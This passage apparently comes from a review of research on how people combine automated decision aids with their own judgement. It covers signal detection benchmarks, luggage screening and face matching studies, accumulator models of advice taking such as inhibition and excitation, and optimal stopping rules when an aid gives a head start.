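| 93% | 1.29 | 84.1% | 92.8% | 94.7% |
| 96% | 1.59 | 84.1% | 94.8% | 96.6% |

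Ignoring the 60% aid loses at most half a point of accuracy, so an experiment would be unlikely to detect any benefit even if people used the aid perfectly. Ignoring the 96% aid loses more than 12 points. The column for half the best shift also shows that the two comparisons can give opposite results. A person who moves halfway beats the 85% aid by about 4 points but falls about 1 point short of the 96% aid, despite making the same error with both. Yet their gain over their own unaided accuracy is twice as large with the 96% aid.

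Harder tasks should have a similar effect, since d′ is in the denominator of c*. If the images were so similar that the person's d′ fell to 1, the best shift after a cue from the 93% aid would double to 2.59. People who don't rely more on the aid as the task gets harder will fall further below the ideal. *Leaving money on the table* (2026) tested both predictions with 127 people, varying the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. Performance with the aid was always below the ideal, and furthest below it when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which are also the conditions in which people have the most to gain from the aid.

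### Searching bags and matching faces

The evidence so far suggests that people use an aid no better in a task that resembles real work than they do when judging coloured dots. Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2022), in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, had participants look for a knife in coloured X-ray images of luggage, with and without a 93% reliable aid that gave its diagnosis as text. Over three experiments they varied whether the diagnosis came before or after the image, how certain the target was, and how often a knife was present. None of these changes made much difference. In all three experiments, people came closest to the coin-tossing model, the least efficient of those compared, and they did much worse relative to the ideal than people sorting dots.

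Probability matching predicted the dot results fairly well but overestimated performance in the luggage task. Designers who use these studies to forecast performance would do better to treat the two models' predictions as a range. It is unclear why the luggage results were worse, but people who have searched a bag and found nothing may have trouble believing a text message that reports a knife without giving its location.

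In face matching, a person decides whether two photographs show the same individual. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed five earlier experiments in which people did this with the help of a facial recognition system. Assisted people were consistently less accurate than the system alone, and in the new analysis their performance was again closest to that of the least efficient models.

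Individual results vary widely around the average, however. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, 160 people matched faces with help from a simulated system that was 95% accurate. On average, the help made them more accurate, but still less accurate than the system, while 46.3% of them equalled or exceeded its accuracy. Some of these may simply have accepted every verdict. Participants who said they trusted the system gained more from it, and also seemed more likely to accept its mistakes.

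### A timid shift or occasional deference

There are two main explanations of the shortfall. The first, which comes from a 1985 model by Robinson and Sorkin, is that people combine the cue with their own impression on every trial but move their cutoff too little. The rival explanation is that people form their own opinion without using the cue, and when the aid disagrees, they give in to it with some fixed probability and otherwise ignore it.

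Anyone who often agrees with an aid will appear to have moved their cutoff towards its answer, even someone who settles disagreements by tossing a coin. Looking at which advice people reject can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the aid says "orange" and a person's cutoff has moved to −0.6. They accept the advice if the image looks slightly blue, with an impression of −0.3, but always reject it if the image looks strongly blue, at −2. Someone who gives in at random is equally likely to reject the advice in either case.

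Bartlett and McCarley could not distinguish the shifting cutoff from random deference using their dot images. The shifting cutoff scored 2,375 and random deference 2,374 on a measure of fit that penalises complexity. Lower scores are better, and a difference of 3 to 7 counts as considerable evidence. Bartlett and McCarley preferred the shifting cutoff because random deference fitted the data only if people's rates of deferring to the aid were spread evenly from never to always, and they thought it unlikely that people would vary so much.

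That argument is not very strong, since people do seem to differ this much in some tasks. In *Effects of Decision Type and Aid Accuracy on User Performance*, Mahoney and Houpt (2019) asked 47 students to judge quickly whether bars were short or long. When the students had to press "agree" or "disagree" in response to a 95% accurate aid, some agreed almost at once whatever it recommended, while others took about as long as they did when choosing the answer themselves. But this split did not appear when students with the same aid chose the answer themselves, which is how the participants sorting dots responded. Some students may have deferred because of the agree-or-disagree format.

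*Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments designed to test the explanations against each other. Participants decided whether numerical readings came from a signal or from noise. The task was easier for some groups because their signal and noise readings were further apart on average. Numbers suit this purpose because an experimenter knows how strong the evidence was on each trial, whereas nobody knows exactly how orange an image looked to a participant.

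Tikhomirov and colleagues fitted the shifting cutoff, the deference model, and a mixture in which people choose at random between the two strategies on every trial. The mixture fitted best, which suggests that people sometimes weigh the aid's advice against their own evidence but shift their cutoff too little, and at other times simply defer to the aid. Its better fit is less surprising than a simpler model's would be, because a mixture can reproduce either strategy by using it on every trial. The result still counts against the view that an insufficient shift alone explains how people use the aid. It doesn't explain why a person defers on one trial and not on the next.

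People may shift their cutoff too little because they overrate their own ability or underrate the aid. By the formula for c*, a person who believes their own d′ is 4 when it is really 2 will move the cutoff exactly half as far as they should. A person who judges their own d′ correctly but takes a 93% reliable aid to be about 78% reliable will make the same mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tried to separate these two beliefs in an online fact-checking experiment with AI predictions. People responded too little to the predictions, more because they were overconfident in their own information than because they underrated the AI. If the same holds for the dot and luggage tasks, telling people how good the aid is will help little, though telling them how good they themselves are might help more.

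### One source at a time

Researchers can also use response times to test whether people combine the two sources. In *Do people use all information when making decisions with an automated aid?*, Kneeland and Houpt (2021) asked participants to judge lengths quickly with help from a reliable but imperfect aid. They analysed the response times with Systems Factorial Technology, a set of methods for testing whether people process two sources of information together or in turn, and whether they stop after one.

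An experimenter makes each source, the aid and the picture, either quick or slow to process, which gives four combinations. If people rely on a single source in each decision, slowing the aid delays only the decisions based on the aid, and slowing the picture delays only the others. The effects of the two delays then add up at every point in the distribution of response times. If people wait until they have processed both sources, the effects no longer add up at every point, even if they do on average.

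Kneeland and Houpt found the pattern expected if people use one source for each answer and stop there. It held in all their conditions, including those that paid people for good performance and those that exposed them to the aid's failures during training. A further analysis of the answers suggested that people used both the aid and the picture over many trials, apparently switching between them.

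This fits the benchmarks surprisingly well. Settling every disagreement by coin toss gives the same accuracy as using only the aid on a random half of the trials and only one's own judgement on the rest. Probability matching with an aid that is 93% accurate is equivalent to using only the aid on a random 93% of trials. A person who is right 84% of the time alone and relies on this aid for two trials in three will be right about 90% of the time, which is roughly how accurate the participants sorting dots were.

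But the length task rewarded speed, and using only one source is an obvious way to save time. People who sorted dots had no deadline. Tikhomirov and colleagues' findings also suggest that people weigh both sources on some trials. Kneeland and Houpt's result is good evidence that people can alternate between an aid and their own eyes, but weaker evidence that they do so when there is no hurry.

### Looking time and further observations

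The dot images stayed on the screen until the participant answered, so people could choose how long to look. The evidence was fixed because they could not get a second image of the same sample. The benchmark comparisons use only the answers, and the fitted models assume that a person's own judgement is as sensitive with the aid as without it.

That assumption may be wrong. In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident. If a participant with an aid studies the image less carefully, their own d′ might fall from 2 to 1.5, and the best achievable accuracy with a 93% aid would fall from 94.7% to 93.5%. Less careful looking could then explain part of what looks like poor combining. It can't explain all of it, because a person could reach 93% by accepting every verdict without looking at the image, and the participants reached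 only about 90%.

Looking less could also be sensible, because a person who reaches 90% in half the usual time has saved time, which d′ does not measure. Someone who doubts an aid's verdict on a dot image has to accept or overrule it on the evidence at hand, so excessive doubt leads directly to errors. An operator who doubts a highlighted ship can instead make another move and watch what happens. The same doubt may then only take extra time, or even improve the final answer, and no experiment with a single fixed picture can measure how often this happens.

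## How advice changes the build-up of evidence within a decision

The benchmark studies mostly left out response times, which can show how a person used the advice. If someone takes half a second longer to overrule an aid than they would have taken to answer alone, they presumably spent that time processing the advice. Researchers can fit evidence-accumulation models to answers and response times together to estimate which part of the decision changed.

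### A race between two answers

Most of this work uses the linear ballistic accumulator, a model that Brown and Heathcote published in 2008. It treats a decision as a race, with one accumulator, or running total of evidence, for each possible answer. In the aircraft task, one accumulator collects evidence for "conflict" and the other for "non-conflict". Every decision then goes through the same steps:

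1. Each accumulator starts with a random amount of evidence, between zero and some maximum.
2. The evidence grows at a steady rate. The rate varies randomly from one decision to the next around an average, which is normally higher for the right answer.
3. The first accumulator to reach its threshold determines the answer.
4. The response time is the length of the race plus the non-decision time, which covers taking in the display and pressing the key.

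In the version that *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) sets out, the evidence after t seconds is the start point plus the rate times t. It follows that:

response time = (threshold − start point) / rate + non-decision time

The model is "linear" because evidence grows in a straight line, and "ballistic" because nothing disturbs the growth once it has begun. Real impressions surely fluctuate from moment to moment, and related models include that noise. This model keeps the mathematics simple by limiting the randomness in the race to the start points and rates.

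Suppose two aircraft are in conflict, both thresholds are 2, and the non-decision time is 0.3 seconds. The "conflict" accumulator starts at 0.4 and grows by 1.0 a second, so it would finish after 1.6 + 0.3 = 1.9 seconds. The "non-conflict" accumulator happens to start at 0.8 and grows by 0.8 a second, so it finishes after 1.5 + 0.3 = 1.8 seconds. Because the "non-conflict" accumulator finishes first, the person gives the wrong answer.

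Now suppose an aid correctly recommends "conflict". The advice could rescue this decision in several ways.

| What the advice changes | "Conflict" finishes | "Non-conflict" finishes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.9 s | 1.8 s | Wrong, at 1.8 s |
| "Conflict" rate rises from 1.0 to 1.3 | 1.5 s | 1.8 s | Right, at 1.5 s |
| "Non-conflict" rate falls from 0.8 to 0.5 | 1.9 s | 2.7 s | Right, at 1.9 s |
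| Both thresholds rise from 2 to 3 | 2.9 s | 3.05 s | Right, at 2.9 s |

Strickland and colleagues call the rise in the recommended answer's rate excitation, and the fall in the other answer's rate inhibition. Only excitation can produce an answer from advice alone. If a person ignored the aircraft and the advice added 1.0 per second to the recommended answer, that answer would go from zero to a threshold of 2 in two seconds. If the advice added only 0.2 per second, it would take ten seconds, longer than the eight allowed in the aircraft task. Inhibition only slows an answer, so with inhibition alone the person would still need evidence from the aircraft to reach either threshold.

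### What each route predicts

Any of these changes can make correct advice helpful, so researchers can't distinguish them by accuracy alone. Response times are more useful, especially the times for correct answers that people give despite wrong advice.

| Change | When the advice is right | When the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Excitation | More accurate, and correct answers come faster | Less accurate, but correct answers are no slower |
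| Inhibition | More accurate, with correct answers about as fast as before | Less accurate, and correct answers come more slowly |
| Higher thresholds for both answers | More accurate and slower | More accurate and slower |

Under excitation, wrong advice makes evidence for the wrong answer build up faster and does not change the rate for the right answer. The right answer wins less often, and its wins are if anything a little faster than usual, because only its quick finishes still come first. Under inhibition, wrong advice slows the build-up of evidence for the right answer. Right advice under inhibition can make correct answers slightly slower on average, because some slow correct answers that used to lose the race now win it, as in the example.

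People could also adjust the thresholds separately after each recommendation. Requiring less evidence for the recommended answer would look much like excitation, and requiring more for the other answer would look much like inhibition. The shape of the response times can still distinguish a change in rate from a change in threshold. Suppose an accumulator needs 2 more units of evidence to reach its threshold. This takes 1.0 second at a rate of 2 units per second and 2.5 seconds at a rate of 0.8. Cutting both rates by 0.3 increases these times to about 1.2 and 4.0 seconds, while raising the threshold by 0.35 instead increases them to about 1.2 and 2.9. The quick decisions take about the same time either way, so the difference shows up only in the slow ones, and researchers need a great many decisions from each person to detect it.

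### Aircraft conflicts with a 90% reliable aid

In their 2021 experiment, Strickland and colleagues collected 2,400 decisions from each of 24 people over two days, with an aid available for half of the decisions. The two aircraft always flew at right angles and would pass either within 1.5 nautical miles of each other, which counted as a conflict, or at least 8.5 nautical miles apart. The aid's verdict appeared beside both aircraft, replaced by a row of hash marks on unaided trials. The aid was wrong on one randomly chosen trial in every ten. Each of these trials was matched with an unaided trial that had the same aircraft speeds and distances, so that the two could be compared.

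| | Accuracy | Time taken for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 94% | 2.08 s |
| Matching unaided decisions | 89% | 2.03 s |
| Wrong advice | 73% | 2.48 s |
| Matching unaided decisions | 89% | 2.02 s |

Correct advice raised accuracy but did not speed up answers. Wrong advice lowered accuracy and delayed correct answers by nearly half a second. Inhibition would produce this pattern.

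Because the aid was right nine times in ten, aided accuracy was 0.9 × 94 + 0.1 × 73, or about 92%. This was 3 points higher than participants' accuracy without the aid and 2 points higher than the aid's own accuracy. Participants rejected 73% of the wrong advice and 6% of the right advice. The first rate is about 12 times the second, above the ratio of 9 needed to beat a 90% reliable aid. Correct answers took only slightly longer with the aid, about 2.11 seconds on average against 2.03 without it, because wrong advice was rare.

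The 2-point margin over the aid came from 24 people and could easily shrink in a new sample. The conditions were also favourable, because person and aid were about equally accurate and the aid's errors occurred at random. A real conflict detector would probably fail more often on the cases that controllers also find hard.

The bonus scheme may have helped as well. With the aid, each right answer earned a point and most errors lost one, but accepting wrong advice lost nine. In a block of 600 decisions, someone who accepted every recommendation would have gained 540 points and lost 540. Participants did not know the exact penalties, but they knew that accepting wrong advice was penalised much more heavily than rejecting right advice, so they had a good reason to keep examining the aircraft.

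The same scheme also encouraged more scepticism than accuracy alone would justify. The formula for the best cutoff implies that someone with 89% unaided accuracy could reach about 95% with this aid by accepting 98% of its right advice and rejecting only 63% of its wrong advice. Participants fell short because they overturned too many right recommendations. Yet at the group's average accuracy, they would have earned slightly more by ignoring the aid (about 415 points a block, against 373). The incentive therefore probably helped participants using the aid to be more accurate than the aid alone, but kept them below the best possible accuracy.

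### The evidence for inhibition

Strickland and colleagues fitted the linear ballistic accumulator to each person's answers and response times, letting the aid change both rates and thresholds. Thresholds hardly changed. They found both inhibition and excitation, but inhibition was much larger. The estimate for inhibition was 10 to 13 times its uncertainty, compared with 2 to 3 times for excitation. In decisions simulated from the fitted model, inhibition accounted for most of the benefit of right advice and most of the harm from wrong advice.

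They think inhibition lets people use the aid without leaving the decision to it. Differences between participants partly support this. People with stronger inhibition gained more accuracy from the aid, while people with stronger excitation lost more accuracy when it was wrong. Still, inhibition did not fully protect participants. They accepted 27% of the wrong advice, and those who benefited more from right advice also tended to be harmed more by wrong advice (correlation 0.79).

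The effect also weakened with practice. With right and wrong advice weighted equally, correct answers took an average of 0.39 seconds longer with the aid than without it in the first session, and 0.13 seconds longer in the second. Inhibition was smaller in the second session, though still substantial.

### A 75% aid as an adviser, a 95% aid as a trigger

Strickland and colleagues suspected that people would rely on excitation if the aid were clearly better at the task than they were. They tested this in a follow-up with aids that were 75% or 95% reliable. *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2022) describes the follow-up as a test of whether people treat an aid as an adviser or as a trigger for responding. Participants again had to detect aircraft conflicts, and an unaided condition provided a comparison.

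Correct advice again increased accuracy, and wrong advice again caused more errors. When the advice was wrong, participants took longer to answer correctly than they did without the aid. The 75% aid had smaller effects on choices and response times than the 95% aid, and participants trusted it less.

The model pointed to a difference in how people used the two aids. With the 75% aid, they mostly did not accumulate evidence directly from the advice. They treated the aid as an adviser, and evidence from the aircraft had to carry one of the answers to its threshold. With the 95% aid, they accumulated evidence directly from the recommendation, which could therefore push an answer towards its threshold regardless of what the aircraft showed. This is the excitation that had been slight in the first experiment. People who did more of it also reported more trust in the aid. (The correlation leaves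 open whether trust led them to use the aid this way or using it this way built their trust.)

Both habits look reasonable. If these participants were as accurate unaided as those in the first experiment (89%), and their errors were unrelated to the aid's, the 75% aid could have raised their accuracy to at most about 91%, so they had little to lose by relying on it less. The 95% aid could have raised their accuracy to 97%, and just copying it would have given them 95%.

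Direct accumulation makes it harder to improve on the aid. If an aid is 95% reliable and a person rejects 4% of its correct advice, they must reject more than 76% of its wrong advice to be more accurate than the aid. But when the aid is wrong, excitation speeds up the wrong answer.

In their 2026 modelling guide, Strickland and colleagues conclude that people rely largely on inhibition when the aid is no more accurate than they are, and start to use excitation when it is more accurate. This is a plausible reading of the results with 75%, 90% and 95% reliable aids, but a simpler rule, such as trusting any aid that is right 95% of the time, would also fit them. Giving people the same aid on easier and harder aircraft pairs would help distinguish these explanations, because their own accuracy would change while the aid's stayed the same.

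### More caution with advice labelled as AI

Thresholds hardly changed in the 2021 aircraft experiment, but they may depend on where people think the advice comes from. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments in which people judged whether X-rays showed a broken bone. In each, 46 participants saw 196 images twice, once with advice supposedly from an AI and once with advice supposedly from people. The supposed human advisers were other participants in the first experiment and trained radiologists in the second. Participants pressed a key to agree or disagree with the advice, and a message urged them to hurry if they took too long.

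Participants answered more slowly when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI rather than from radiologists, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 milliseconds in the second. In the first experiment, they agreed with both sources equally often. In the second, they agreed slightly less often with the AI than with the radiologists when the advice correctly reported no fracture (88% of the time, against 92%).

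In the fitted model, the delay came from higher thresholds. In the first experiment, the distance to the threshold for agreeing with correct advice was 3.51 for human advice and 3.90 for AI advice. At the estimated rate of 4.01 a second, covering the extra distance takes about a tenth of a second, which is close to the measured delay. The best-fitting model had the same accumulation rates for both sources in the first experiment. In the second, it had different rates, but their averages were nearly identical, for example 4.70 for agreeing with correct human advice and 4.64 for correct AI advice. People seem to have accumulated evidence equally fast under both labels, but to have required slightly more of it when the label was "AI".

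The evidence for higher thresholds is fairly good in the first experiment and weaker in the second. For agreeing with correct advice, the probability that the AI threshold was higher fell from 99% in the first experiment to 82% in the second. For disagreeing with correct advice, it fell from 82% to 31%, so the second experiment slightly favors a lower threshold.

The threshold estimates also have a problem. People set a threshold before they know the answer, so it should not depend on whether the advice turns out to be right. Strickland and colleagues held thresholds equal for conflicts and non-conflicts for the same reason. But the models that fitted the X-ray data best used different thresholds for right and wrong advice, and versions without this difference fitted clearly worse. For agreeing with human advice in the first experiment, the distances were 3.51 and 2.58, a much larger gap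 than any between AI and human advice. Something other than caution was probably affecting the estimates, and it may also have affected the small difference between the labels.

These results are compatible with the aircraft experiments because the two sets of experiments made different comparisons. The X-ray experiments had no unaided condition, so they show that people were more cautious with AI advice than with human advice, but not whether either kind made them more cautious than they would be alone. The advice was also right only 60% to 67% of the time. In the first experiment, participants agreed with 82% of the right advice and 26% of the wrong advice, so they were right about 79% of the time. Even without advice, they would almost certainly have been more accurate than this adviser, so some caution was appropriate.

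Labels sometimes do change accumulation rates. *A race to belief* (2025) reports that when people chose between an AI and a human as a source of information, evidence accumulated towards the AI in situations about knowledge and towards the human in social situations. But choosing whom to ask is a different decision from judging an X-ray with the advice already on the screen.

### How far the inference to inhibition can go

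The 2026 guide by Strickland and colleagues states the current form of the model very compactly. The starting point is the rate at which evidence for each answer grows when people judge the same kind of aircraft pair unaided. Advice then adds or subtracts a fixed amount:

rate of the recommended answer = unaided rate + excitation

rate of the other answer = unaided rate − inhibition

The same two amounts apply whether the advice is right or wrong, which makes sense because the person does not know which it is. This simplicity is a strength, because only two numbers have to account for both the benefit of right advice and the harm from wrong advice, across whole distributions of response times.

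The guide applies this model to a newer aircraft experiment, in which people sometimes also had to watch for particular call signs. Removing excitation and inhibition together worsened the fit by more than 3,000 points on measures where a few points already matter, which is overwhelming evidence that advice changed the accumulation rates. But the comparison did not remove inhibition on its own, so it cannot show how much of the better fit came from inhibition slowing one answer and how much from excitation speeding up the other.

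Estimates of the separate effects were less decisive. When people also had to watch for call signs, the data favoured some inhibition over none by a factor of 547. In the plain version of the task, which is closer to the 2021 experiment, that factor was 1.001, so the data favoured neither. The same analysis nonetheless put the probability that inhibition was positive in the plain task at over 99%. Both results can hold because the probability is calculated on the assumption that advice has some effect on the rate, while the factor also allows for no effect. The result for excitation in the plain task was similarly ambiguous, with the data slightly favouring no effect.

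The distinction between excitation and inhibition also depends on the type of model. *Knowing When to Move* (2026) explains that race models keep a separate total for each answer, while relative-evidence models such as the drift–diffusion model track only the difference between them. In a relative-evidence model, anything that favours "conflict" counts equally against "non-conflict", so inhibition is not separate from excitation. A simple model of this kind would predict that correct advice speeds up correct answers, which did not happen in 2021.

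Reading time might explain why not. Strickland and colleagues estimated a single non-decision time for each person, covering aided and unaided decisions alike. Yet reading "CONFLICT" presumably takes longer than disregarding a row of hash marks. If it took an extra 0.2 seconds, then apart from reading, right advice made correct answers about 0.15 seconds faster and wrong advice made them about 0.26 seconds slower. The effects would be much closer to symmetrical, and some of what looks like inhibition would be reading. (People may of course read the advice while they are already taking in the aircraft, in which case the correction would be smaller.)

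Another possible explanation is that people judge the aircraft as usual and look again only if the advice contradicts them, without any steady inhibition. When the advice is right, they look again on roughly the 11% of trials where they would have been wrong, so accuracy rises and the average time barely changes. When it is wrong, they look again on most of the trials where they would have been right, so nearly every correct answer comes late, and some people switch to the aid's answer. This would produce the same pattern of averages as inhibition. Strickland and colleagues suggest that researchers with too little data to fit the model could identify inhibition from that pattern, but it is not specific enough.

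Their own case rests on more than the averages, because the model also fitted the spread of response times. They also tested a version in which the recommendation shifted the thresholds, as if people read the advice first and gave its answer a head start, and found no support for it. The published comparisons do not rule out a second look at the aircraft, or a longer non-decision time with the aid. Eye tracking could test for a second look, because people should then make extra glances at the aircraft only when the advice disagrees with their first impression.

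People may also differ in how they use advice. In *Is it auto or manual?*, Liang, Donkin and Newell (2021) gave people a 70% reliable aid for judging the direction of moving dots. Their response times revealed at least two groups. One quickly agreed with the aid, and the other worked to combine its recommendation with the evidence from the dots. An average over both groups would show moderate excitation and a moderate delay, a pattern that might not describe any participant. Averaging is less of a worry for the 2021 aircraft experiment, where inhibition appeared more consistently across participants than excitation did.

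Inhibition is therefore a good description of how people used a 90% reliable aid to judge two aircraft, and the best supported one so far, but it is not yet an established mechanism. The evidence for the delay after wrong advice is stronger, because the delay appeared in both aircraft experiments and the finding does not depend on any model.

### From two aircraft to a crowded screen

Even a well-supported model of the aircraft task might not apply to a screen full of objects. *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence Accumulation Modeling* (Boag et al., 2025) stresses that conclusions from these models are valid only if the task closely matches the model's assumptions. The linear ballistic accumulator assumes that evidence for every answer starts to grow at once and continues at a steady rate. This assumption is tolerable for two aircraft in plain view, but someone searching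 a crowded display gets hardly any evidence about an object until they look at it.

An aid that highlights an object also changes where people look, which could reverse the effect on time. Suppose a person checks six objects one after another, taking half a second for each, and always recognises the target. Without help, they find it after 3.5 checks on average, or 1.75 seconds. If an aid highlights the target and they look there first, they need only 0.5 seconds. If it highlights the wrong object, they waste one check and then search the other five, which takes 2.0 seconds on average in total. Right advice therefore shortens the search by 1.25 seconds, while wrong advice lengthens it by only 0.25 seconds. In the aircraft task, right advice saved no time and wrong advice slowed decisions by 0.46 seconds.

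Strickland and colleagues have the same reservation about their own result. They note that their task needed no visual search, and that an aid that reliably directs attention would probably make people faster. A researcher who fitted a race model to data from such a search might well find a higher accumulation rate for the highlighted object and call it excitation, even if the person had only looked there sooner and judged the object just as carefully as they would have without the aid.

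## When to stop gathering evidence, with and without an aid

In the hostile-ship task, the operator must decide after each move whether to make another. In the 1940s, statisticians found the best rule for a simpler version of this problem, with two possible answers and equally informative observations. The rule also shows how good advice should affect accuracy and the number of observations.

### Adding up evidence to a threshold

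The rule is the sequential probability ratio test. After each observation, the person updates the odds on each answer, and stops once the odds on one of them are high enough. Suppose the answers are A and B, and each observation points to the right one with a probability of 0.6, independently of the others. An observation that points to A is then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if A is right as if B is right, so it multiplies the odds on A by 1.5. An observation that points to B divides them by 1.5. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

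log-odds on A = starting log-odds + sum of the log-odds of the observations

Each observation for A adds ln 1.5, or about 0.41, to the log-odds of A over B, and each observation for B subtracts the same amount. If A and B are equally likely at the start, the log-odds start at 0 and then depend only on the difference between the two counts. Thirty observations for A and 22 for B are as convincing as 8 for A and none for B.

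Suppose the person stops at a net lead of 8. The odds that the leading answer is right are then 1.5⁸, or about 26 to 1, so the person is right 96.2% of the time. The right answer's lead grows by an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per observation. It ends at +8 in 96.2% of decisions and at −8 in the rest, so its average final value is 7.4. The average decision therefore takes 7.4/0.2 = 37 observations.

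Someone who fixed the number of observations in advance would need between 75 and 80 to be equally accurate. The sequential rule needs fewer on average because it stops quickly when the early observations agree and continues longer only when they conflict. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other rule with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever answer is right.

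The best threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with making more observations. In this example, a lead of 8 is best if an error is as bad as making roughly 330 to 470 extra observations. If errors matter less than that, the person should stop at a smaller lead. But the threshold should stay the same throughout a decision, because a person with a lead of 4 has the same prospects after 10 observations as after 100. Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017) calculated in *Time-varying decision boundaries* that a constant threshold is also best for someone who makes many such decisions in a row, all equally hard, and wants the most reward per unit of time.

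### Independent advice as a head start

An aid's advice is one more piece of evidence. If the aid is right with probability r, and its errors are unrelated to the person's observations, its advice shifts the log-odds towards the recommended answer by

ln(r / (1 − r))

The sum now starts at this amount instead of zero. An aid that is right 83.5% of the time contributes ln(0.835/0.165) = 1.62, which is four times the 0.41 from a single observation. The person therefore starts with a lead of 4 for the recommended answer. They need a further lead of 4 to confirm it, or a lead of 12 in the other direction to overrule the aid.

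When the advice is right, the person now takes about 20 observations and is right 99.4% of the time. When it is wrong, they take about 44 and are right 80% of the time. Overall accuracy stays at 96.2%, and the average number of observations falls from 37 to about 24.

Accuracy stays the same because the person still stops at odds of 26 to 1, which the aid helps them reach sooner. They could instead use the aid to become more accurate. Raising the threshold to 10 would increase accuracy by 2 points, to 98.3%, but would take 35 observations on average. If avoiding an error is worth 400 observations, that gain is worth about 8 observations but requires 11 more. When the penalty per observation is constant and the quality of the evidence is steady, the best policy is to use the aid only to save observations.

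People who make fewer observations with an aid are therefore not necessarily complacent, and this includes the people in the hostile-ship experiment, who made fewer moves when they had one. Complacency would mean giving the advice more weight than it deserves. The table shows what happens when a person keeps the threshold of 8 but misjudges this aid. The last column is the average number of observations plus a penalty for errors, with each error counted as 400 observations.

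| Reliability the person assumes | Head start | Average observations | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (ignores the aid) | 0 | 37 | 96.2% | 52 |
| 69% | 2 | 31 | 97.3% | 42 |
| 83.5% (correct) | 4 | 24 | 96.2% | 39 |
| 92% | 6 | 14 | 92.5% | 44 |
| 96.2% (accepts at once) | 8 | 0 | 83.5% | 66 |

The person who somewhat distrusts the aid is more accurate than the ideal user but uses 7 extra observations. The person who somewhat overtrusts the aid makes more errors than they would alone, but uses so many fewer observations that they are still better off overall. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the aid harmed this person, while one who looked only at observations would conclude that it helped them more than it helped the ideal user.

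Advice can reduce the number of observations a person makes only if it comes early. The evidence adds up to the same total in any order, but advice that comes after 30 observations cannot save the person from making those 30. This benefit therefore cannot occur in experiments where people answer once before they see the advice, as they do in most experiments on reliance.

### When the benefit appears as accuracy

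A cap on observations changes the result. Suppose the person in the example can make only nine. Alone, they go by the majority and are right 73% of the time. With the 83.5% aid, they should follow its advice unless their own observations favor the other answer by at least 5. They are then right 85% of the time, which is 12 percentage points better than the person alone but less than 2 points better than the aid alone. Almost all of the benefit is now in accuracy, because the person runs out of observations long before the evidence is strong enough to stop.

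When a deadline may fall at any moment, the best threshold similarly declines as the deadline becomes more likely, according to work by Frazier and Yu that Malhotra and colleagues describe. A head start of 4 from the aid reaches a threshold of 4 but gets only halfway to a threshold of 8, so a person under time pressure should accept advice that they would otherwise have checked.

Advice can also be strong enough to pass the threshold alone. In the worked example, this happens at a reliability of 96.2%, which equals the person's unaided accuracy because the threshold is the level of certainty at which the person is willing to answer. Malhotra and colleagues found the same thing when they varied how likely one answer was at the outset. With observations that were 70% accurate, the best threshold was a lead of 5 for either answer. When one answer had a 70% chance from the start, the thresholds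 became 4 for that answer and 6 for the other, a shift of one observation. When it had a 97% chance, the best policy was to choose it without making any observations.

If the aid is less reliable than the person is alone, the ideal user matches their own unaided accuracy with fewer observations. If the aid is more reliable, the ideal user accepts its advice at once and matches its accuracy. The pair is therefore never more accurate than the better of the two, apart from small effects that arise because observations come in whole numbers. This complicates the usual comparisons of the pair with the person alone and with the aid alone. When people can gather as much evidence as they like, with the same penalty for each observation, they may be using a good aid perfectly even if the pair fails to beat it. When the amount of evidence is fixed, the same failure means that the person has wasted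 information.

This conclusion assumes that the person knows how reliable the aid is. Someone who is unsure may have good reason to check even an accurate aid for a while to find out whether they can trust it.

The best time to stop also depends on whether the evidence is equally good in every decision. In another of Malhotra and colleagues' calculations, the observations were 70% accurate in half the decisions and worthless in the other half. A person cannot tell at first which kind of decision they face, but a long run of observations without a clear lead for either answer suggests that the observations are worthless. When both answers were equally likely at the start, the best threshold fell from 4 to zero over 44 observations. When one answer had a 70% chance at the start, it eventually became right to choose that answer even if the observations leaned slightly against it. An operator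 who defers to an aid after many inconclusive observations may therefore be reasoning well, provided that the aid is still reliable when the operator's own evidence is poor.

In mixed conditions, however, the best threshold fell noticeably only when some decisions were close to impossible. In a mixture of very easy decisions (95% accurate observations) and fairly hard ones (60%), it rose from 4 to 6, because a long decision was probably a hard one that warranted more evidence.

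### Can independent advice make a careful person less accurate?

In the cases so far, a person who weighs an independent aid correctly has never lost accuracy. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, asked how generally this holds. In their model, a person receives AI advice, chooses how much more information to buy, and then acts. They judged the advice by the quality of the final action and left out the cost of the information, as an employer might when they can see a worker's decisions but not the effort behind them.

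They proved that if the world can be in only two states, advice never lowers the expected quality of the decision, whatever the possible actions and payoffs. In the worked example, accuracy neither rises nor falls, which is the worst outcome the proof allows.

When there are three possible states, advice can make decisions worse. Chen and colleagues give the example of a treatment that helps low-risk patients a little, helps severe cases a lot, and harms a third group. Without advice, a doctor would order tests before deciding, but some advice makes the doctor confident enough to skip tests that would have improved the decision. The doctor is acting sensibly given what tests cost, but patients get worse decisions. Wherever harmful advice is possible, there is a way to make advice steadily more informative that first worsens decisions and only later improves them.

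The guarantee does extend to any number of states if the task is to name the true one, all errors are equally bad, and the effort of gathering information follows a standard measure of how much uncertainty it removes. Picking one hostile ship out of six meets the first two conditions. The third is more doubtful because it implies that gathering evidence takes less effort when there is less left to learn, whereas a move at sea takes as long after good advice as before it.

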